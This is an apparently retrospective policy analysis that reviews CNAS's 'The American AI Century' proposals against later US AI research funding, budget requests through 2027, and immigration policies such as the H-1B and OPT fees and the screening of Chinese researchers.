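The 2027 budget request favours computing and weapons over basic science. It includes $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers but would cut the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university computer science, by 55 percent (Buntz, *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*, 2026). The Pentagon wants $54.6 billion to develop drones and other autonomous systems, up from $226 million the year before (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon officials broadly detail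 $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, 2026).

That one request is more than twice the CNAS target, but only $1 billion of it is in the regular budget, and the rest depends on a separate bill. CNAS also wanted a different kind of spending, with priority for risky basic research that companies have little reason to fund. The same budget would cut the Pentagon's basic research by $207 million and its applied research by almost $1.1 billion, according to the University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026).

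The administration's main civilian effort is the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up research in other sciences. Scientific American noted that it had no defined budget when it began in November 2025. In July 2026 agencies committed more than $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* reported that the money will support 278 projects, chosen from over 5,000 applications. This is a large sum for federal AI research, but much of the work applies AI to other fields, and the commitment is one-off rather than annual.

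### Science money that Congress authorised but did not provide

The factory subsidies and the science provisions of the CHIPS and Science Act worked differently. Congress appropriated the factory money in the Act itself, so Commerce could start awarding it. For science, Congress mostly authorised higher spending and left the actual sums to later annual budgets. It authorised $81 billion for the NSF over five years, but the money fell far short:

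| Fiscal year | Authorised for the NSF | Provided |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $15.6 billion | $9.1 billion |
| 2025 | $16.7 billion | $9.1 billion |
| 2026 | $17.8 billion | $8.8 billion |
| 2027 | $18.9 billion | $3.9 billion requested |

CNAS had asked for more AI research money for universities. It worried that academics were leaving for companies with better pay, data and computing, and that fewer experts would be left to teach the next generation. By 2026 White House policy had moved further from this advice. The Next Web reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wanted to direct more research money to individual scientists instead of universities.

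### Computing for researchers

Academics gave limited access to computing as one of their reasons for leaving universities. CNAS suggested expanding the NSF's arrangements with cloud companies, adding capacity at government computing centres, and offering tax incentives to companies that donated computing to universities.

The main result was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing, data and software for researchers. Congress ordered a study of it in the defence act for fiscal 2021, and in January 2023 the study's task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. The NSF started a pilot a year later with other agencies and with companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, which contributed computing and other support. This resembles the CNAS idea of donated computing, but without the special tax incentive. The pilot gave many researchers access to computing,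 but it was far smaller than the system the task force had designed.

The Genesis Mission may provide much more. It uses a Department of Energy platform to connect researchers with data, computing and AI tools, and the department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests money for several new AI supercomputers. But the mission concentrates on challenges the government chooses, while CNAS also wanted to help start-ups and small colleges that could not afford computing for their own ideas.

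### China's total research spending

China did not pass the United States in total research spending in 2019, the earliest date in the CNAS forecast. The National Science Board later put American spending that year at $656 billion, about 25 percent more than China's $526 billion, after adjusting for differences in prices.

The direction was right, though. OECD figures published in March 2025 showed China's spending, adjusted for prices, only about 5 percent behind that of the United States in 2023. The adjustment matters a great deal because researchers' salaries are lower in China. At market exchange rates, China spent roughly $470 billion in 2023, far less than the United States.

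Comparing total research spending was also a poor way to judge the two countries' positions in AI, because China nearly closed that gap while American companies kept a large advantage in AI computing power.

### Private money

Companies now spend far more on AI than the government does. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it on data centres and chips for AI. Federal spending on AI research in fiscal 2025 was about 1 percent of that amount. In early 2026 the four companies told investors to expect around $650 billion of capital investment that year. Most of this money buys buildings and equipment rather than research itself, but those purchases also determine which experiments the companies' researchers can run.

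CNAS recognized that American companies were a major strength and wanted the government to encourage them, partly by keeping the research tax credit and considering faster write-offs for research equipment. Congress took a similar step in July 2025 by restoring immediate deductions for domestic research costs and for most new equipment. But CNAS argued that private spending could not replace public money, because companies underfund basic research whose benefits are distant or hard to keep to themselves. It also cited a Congressional Budget Office finding that federal research spending encourages companies to do more research of their own.

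Events since 2019 are evidence against the more urgent part of this case. The government spent far less than CNAS wanted, yet American companies built the world's leading AI models. They relied mostly on methods from their own laboratories and growing numbers of conventional chips, not on the superconducting artificial neurons that CNAS mentioned as a possible breakthrough. SCSP (2024), a think tank that grew out of NSCAI, still argued for more public research money but also credited rich companies such as Google and OpenAI with giving the United States a strong advantage.

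The argument about basic research holds up better, because its benefits can take decades to appear. The Air Force and the NSF supported Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton's early work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Some forty years later, AI companies use reinforcement learning to train their best models. If the government underfunded such work between 2020 and 2025, the loss would not be visible yet. That is a good reason to fund basic research, but it does not support CNAS's claim that the country needed $25 billion a year by 2025 to stay ahead.

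## Foreign talent, visas and security screening

CNAS wanted the United States to admit and keep more foreign AI researchers, while screening out the few who might pass technology to China's military. It estimated that foreign nationals made up more than half of the country's top AI talent. Improving schools would take a generation to produce more American scientists, while skilled immigrants could start work at once.

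### The barriers in 2019

Technology companies relied most on the H-1B, a temporary, employer-sponsored work visa. Congress caps new H-1Bs at 85,000 a year, including 20,000 for people with graduate degrees. The cap had not changed since 2005. In 2017 employers filed 236,000 applications, and a lottery decided which ones the government would process. Universities and non-profit research institutes are exempt, so the cap mainly limits companies.

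CNAS also reported that denials of new H-1B applications rose from 6 percent in fiscal 2015 to 32 percent in fiscal 2019. The 32 percent figure appears to cover only the first quarter of fiscal 2019. The National Foundation for American Policy, a research group that tracks these decisions, put the rate at 32 percent for that quarter and 21 percent for the full year. The rate fell to 4 percent in fiscal 2021 without any action by Congress, after employers won in court and the government withdrew its stricter guidance. The H-1B cap did not change.

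The evidence that Chinese graduates were leaving was weaker. Nearly 87 percent of Chinese doctoral students in the United States between 2005 and 2015 planned to stay. CNAS thought the number staying was shrinking, because 57 percent more Chinese students went home in 2016 than in 2011. But the number of Chinese students at American universities roughly doubled over those years, so more could go home even if the share who stayed did not fall.

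### What CNAS proposed

CNAS recommended raising the overall H-1B cap, removing the cap for people with advanced degrees, simplifying the paperwork, and reserving a share of the visas for start-ups and small technology firms.

"The American AI Century" also recommended that the Labor Department add AI specialists to Schedule A, a list of occupations with a recognised shortage of American workers. Employers sponsoring someone for a green card (permanent residence) normally have to show that no qualified American is available. They can skip this step for Schedule A jobs, such as nursing, which saves time and money. Adding AI specialists to the list would not create more green cards, so applicants from India and China would still face long queues because of limits on each country's share.

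CNAS defended Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets foreign students work in the United States after they graduate, for up to three years if they studied science or engineering. OPT has no cap on participants, and the government granted 172,000 permits to science and engineering students in 2016, up from 73,000 in 2014. Some members of Congress wanted to restrict or abolish the programme.

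The most original proposal was a new visa in three phases. A student with a place on an approved AI graduate course would apply for an "F-prime" visa, pass vetting by the FBI and the State Department, and promise to work in AI in the United States for at least ten years after graduating. Applicants for an ordinary student visa must show that they intend to leave, but the F-prime would allow "dual intent", so students could openly plan to stay.

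On graduating, the student would receive a ten-year green card under the EB-1 category for people of extraordinary ability. The holder would need no sponsor and could work for any American employer or start a company. After nine years of work, they could apply for unconditional permanent residence or citizenship, which the government would grant once the tenth year was complete.

The freedom to change jobs is an advantage over the H-1B, which ties workers to a sponsor. But EB-1 green cards have annual and per-country limits, and CNAS did not say whether the new cards would count towards them. If they did, Chinese and Indian graduates could face a queue for the cards, despite the certainty the programme was meant to offer.

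### Congress and the Biden administration

Recruiting more foreign talent had official support. NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) urged the government to recruit "the best minds from around the world". Congress came closest to acting in February 2022, when the House passed the America COMPETES Act. The bill would have exempted people with doctorates in science and engineering, and some with master's degrees, from the annual limits on green cards. This would have gone further than Schedule A because it addressed the green card backlog. Senate Republicans, including Charles Grassley, opposed putting immigration measures in the bill, and negotiators left the exemption out of the CHIPS and Science Act that summer.

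President Biden took up the Schedule A idea in an October 2023 executive order on AI, which directed the Labor Department to ask the public whether AI and other technical jobs belonged on the list. The department published its questions that December but added no occupations before Biden left office, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The Biden administration did more with powers it already had. In January 2022 it added 22 fields of study to the STEM extension of Optional Practical Training (OPT) and explained how scientists and engineers could qualify for existing visas for people of exceptional ability. These changes helped some of the people CNAS wanted to attract. Congress did not raise the H-1B cap or create the three-phase visa.

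### The $100,000 H-1B fee

In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for a new H-1B visa. Employers had typically paid $2,000 to $5,000, according to *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (Raymond, 2026). The fee made hiring from abroad hardest for the start-ups that CNAS had wanted to help. But it did not apply to renewals or to people already in the country on student visas, who receive a large share of new H-1Bs. A Chinese graduate of an American AI programme could still move from a student visa to an H-1B without the fee.

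Twenty states sued over the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, and on 8 June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin ruled in their favour, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). He held that the fee was a tax Congress had never authorised and that the administration had skipped the required rulemaking. The White House replied that the president may restrict the entry of any class of foreigners, as IANS's *White House Vows to Appeal Ruling Striking Down $100K H-1B Fee* (2026) reported. In July an appeals court in Boston refused to suspend the ruling.

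Trump extended the order in September 2026 even though the government still could not collect the fee. Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026) reported that two appeals were pending, the government's in Boston and one by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that had lost its own challenge before a different judge. The extension runs to 21 September 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). A separate order calls for closer scrutiny of companies accused of laying off Americans while using H-1B workers.

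The administration also changed the lottery, while keeping the number of visas at 85,000. Under a rule issued in December 2025, applicants' chances depend on how their pay compares with that of others in the same occupation and area. Someone at the highest of four wage levels gets four entries, and someone at the lowest gets one. This probably helps well-paid AI researchers and hurts start-ups that offer shares in place of a high salary.

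Raymond noted that few employers paid the fee, but it may still have deterred applications. PTI's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026) reported a 92 percent drop in registrations by large IT outsourcing firms. The new lottery may explain part of the drop. These firms often hire lower-paid staff from abroad, so fewer registrations from them could leave more visas for AI companies.

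### A price on work permits

In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed a fee on Optional Practical Training (OPT), the programme CNAS had called critically important. DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) would set the fee at $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one, for a total of $100,000 for a science graduate who used all three years. The university would have to pay before it could recommend the student for a permit.

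*DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program to Protect American Jobs* (2026) calls OPT "a pipeline for cheap foreign labor" and describes cases in which schools, employers and students abused the programme, some through "pay-to-stay" schemes. DHS expects the fee to make universities more selective. The complaint about cheap labor has some basis, because most foreign students are exempt from Social Security and Medicare taxes in their first years, which saves their employers 7.65 percent of wages.

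Dozens of colleges objected that they could not afford the fee and that only rich students could take part if colleges passed it on (Alonso, 2026, *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions*). The Chamber of Commerce agreed that the government should fight fraud but argued that a flat fee would fall mostly on people who had done nothing wrong. Legally, it argued that immigration law lets DHS recover the cost of its services, but that the department had taken the amount from the H-1B fee instead of calculating any cost (Shen, 2026, *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training*). DHS relies on its broad power to set the conditions on which foreign students enter the country.

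This fee could hurt AI recruitment more than the H-1B fee. OPT gives graduates time to enter the H-1B lottery more than once, and many of them rely on it to qualify for the exemption for people already in the country. Public comments closed on 9 November 2026, and NoticeWatch's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) listed no effective date. Until DHS issues a final rule, students can use OPT without paying the new fee.

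### Screening Chinese researchers

CNAS cited an Australian estimate that China had sent 500 military scientists to the United States since 2007. It proposed barring researchers from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and giving consular officials authority to refuse other researchers who showed signs of risk, such as Chinese government funding or a very specific interest in defence technology. It wanted Congress to write these powers into law and warned against profiling Chinese students in general.

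Five months later, on 29 May 2020, Trump issued a proclamation without waiting for Congress. It barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with past or present ties to organisations that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which uses civilian technology for military purposes. The ban reached well beyond people tied to the PLA, because a degree from a Chinese university that supported the strategy could be enough to exclude someone. CSET estimated that the ban could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year. Biden left it in place. The timing is weak evidence that CNAS influenced the decision, since bills already before Congress in 2019 contained similar restrictions.

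Later policy was less consistent. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. That August Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. About 266,000 were in the US in the 2024–25 academic year, down from roughly 370,000 before the pandemic.

"The American AI Century" also proposed restoring an FBI advisory board or creating something similar. University leaders and investigators had used the board to discuss espionage from 2005 until the FBI disbanded it in February 2018. At the time of the proposal, the Justice Department was running the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose Chinese ties. Several of those cases collapsed, and the department ended the campaign in 2022. Congress then had the National Science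 Foundation create a centre to share information about research security, which opened in 2024 with $67 million over five years. Universities run the centre, so it does part of the old board's work but does not connect them directly to the FBI.

The government generally adopted the restrictive proposals more readily than the welcoming ones, partly because a president can bar groups of foreigners by proclamation, but only Congress can raise a visa cap or create a new kind of green card. That does not explain the outcome for Schedule A or OPT, which the executive branch controls. There, the second Trump administration sought to protect American workers from foreign competition, which was not CNAS's aim.

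### Where the researchers went

MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, tracked researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It counted roughly the top fifth of them as "top-tier" and used the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for country of origin.

| Share of top-tier AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
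| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |

The American share fell sharply even though Chinese researchers did not leave in large numbers. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that 87 of the 100 leading Chinese researchers it tracked, all of whom had worked at American institutions in 2019, were still at American institutions. China's gain came mostly from training more people and employing them at home. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in 2025 and found that more than half of them had never studied or worked abroad.

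These findings support the view that talented immigrants tend to stay if they can. They also show that visas can achieve only so much, because the United States could not have recruited most of China's new researchers even with very open policies. The Carnegie group arrived before the 2020 proclamation and the recent fees, so its high rate of staying is weak evidence about students who now choose another country.

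### The shortage forecasts

CNAS admitted that nobody could measure the AI talent shortage exactly and used figures from wider fields instead. It described two of them wrongly.

"The American AI Century" said that the United States alone had more than 300,000 unfilled cybersecurity jobs, and that the number would reach 1.8 million by 2022. The 1.8 million matches a 2017 global forecast by the professional body (ISC)². CyberSeek, a website that tracks the American market, counted about 770,000 cybersecurity job advertisements in the year to September 2022, a large increase but less than half the paper's forecast.

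The other forecast was that the country would need 3.5 million science and technology workers by 2025 and that more than 2 million of those jobs would go unfilled. The same numbers appear in a 2015 study by Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute, where they refer to manufacturing jobs of all kinds. Most of the expected openings came from retirements. In 2025 American manufacturers typically had between 400,000 and 500,000 vacancies at a time. Neither forecast is much help in estimating how many AI researchers the country lacked.

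### Wages and displaced workers

CNAS used the shortage to dismiss the main objection to more visas. It called the cap's protection of American workers "unneeded" in AI and computer science, where demand for workers far exceeded supply. Trump, by contrast, justified the H-1B fee by saying that companies had used the programme to "replace, rather than supplement" Americans with cheaper staff.

Evidence suggests that foreign hiring has some effect on wages. John Bound, Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales estimated in 2017 that American computer scientists would have earned 2.6 to 5.1 percent more in 2001 if companies had not been able to hire more foreign ones after 1994. In the same model, consumers and workers in other occupations gained, because the industry grew and its products became cheaper.

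Restrictions may also fail to move jobs to Americans. Britta Glennon, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, found in 2020 that multinational companies short of H-1B visas hired more people abroad, especially in Canada, China and India. Reuters reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, was among the large H-1B users expanding in India in 2026. Moving jobs abroad is a worse outcome than a small fall in wages for a policy meant to keep AI expertise in the United States.

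This reply is more convincing for researchers with rare skills than for ordinary programmers, whom CNAS expected to make up most of the AI workforce. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported in 2025 that 6.1 percent of recent computer science graduates were unemployed. A shortage of leading AI researchers is a much better reason for the three-phase visa than for a higher H-1B cap for every occupation.
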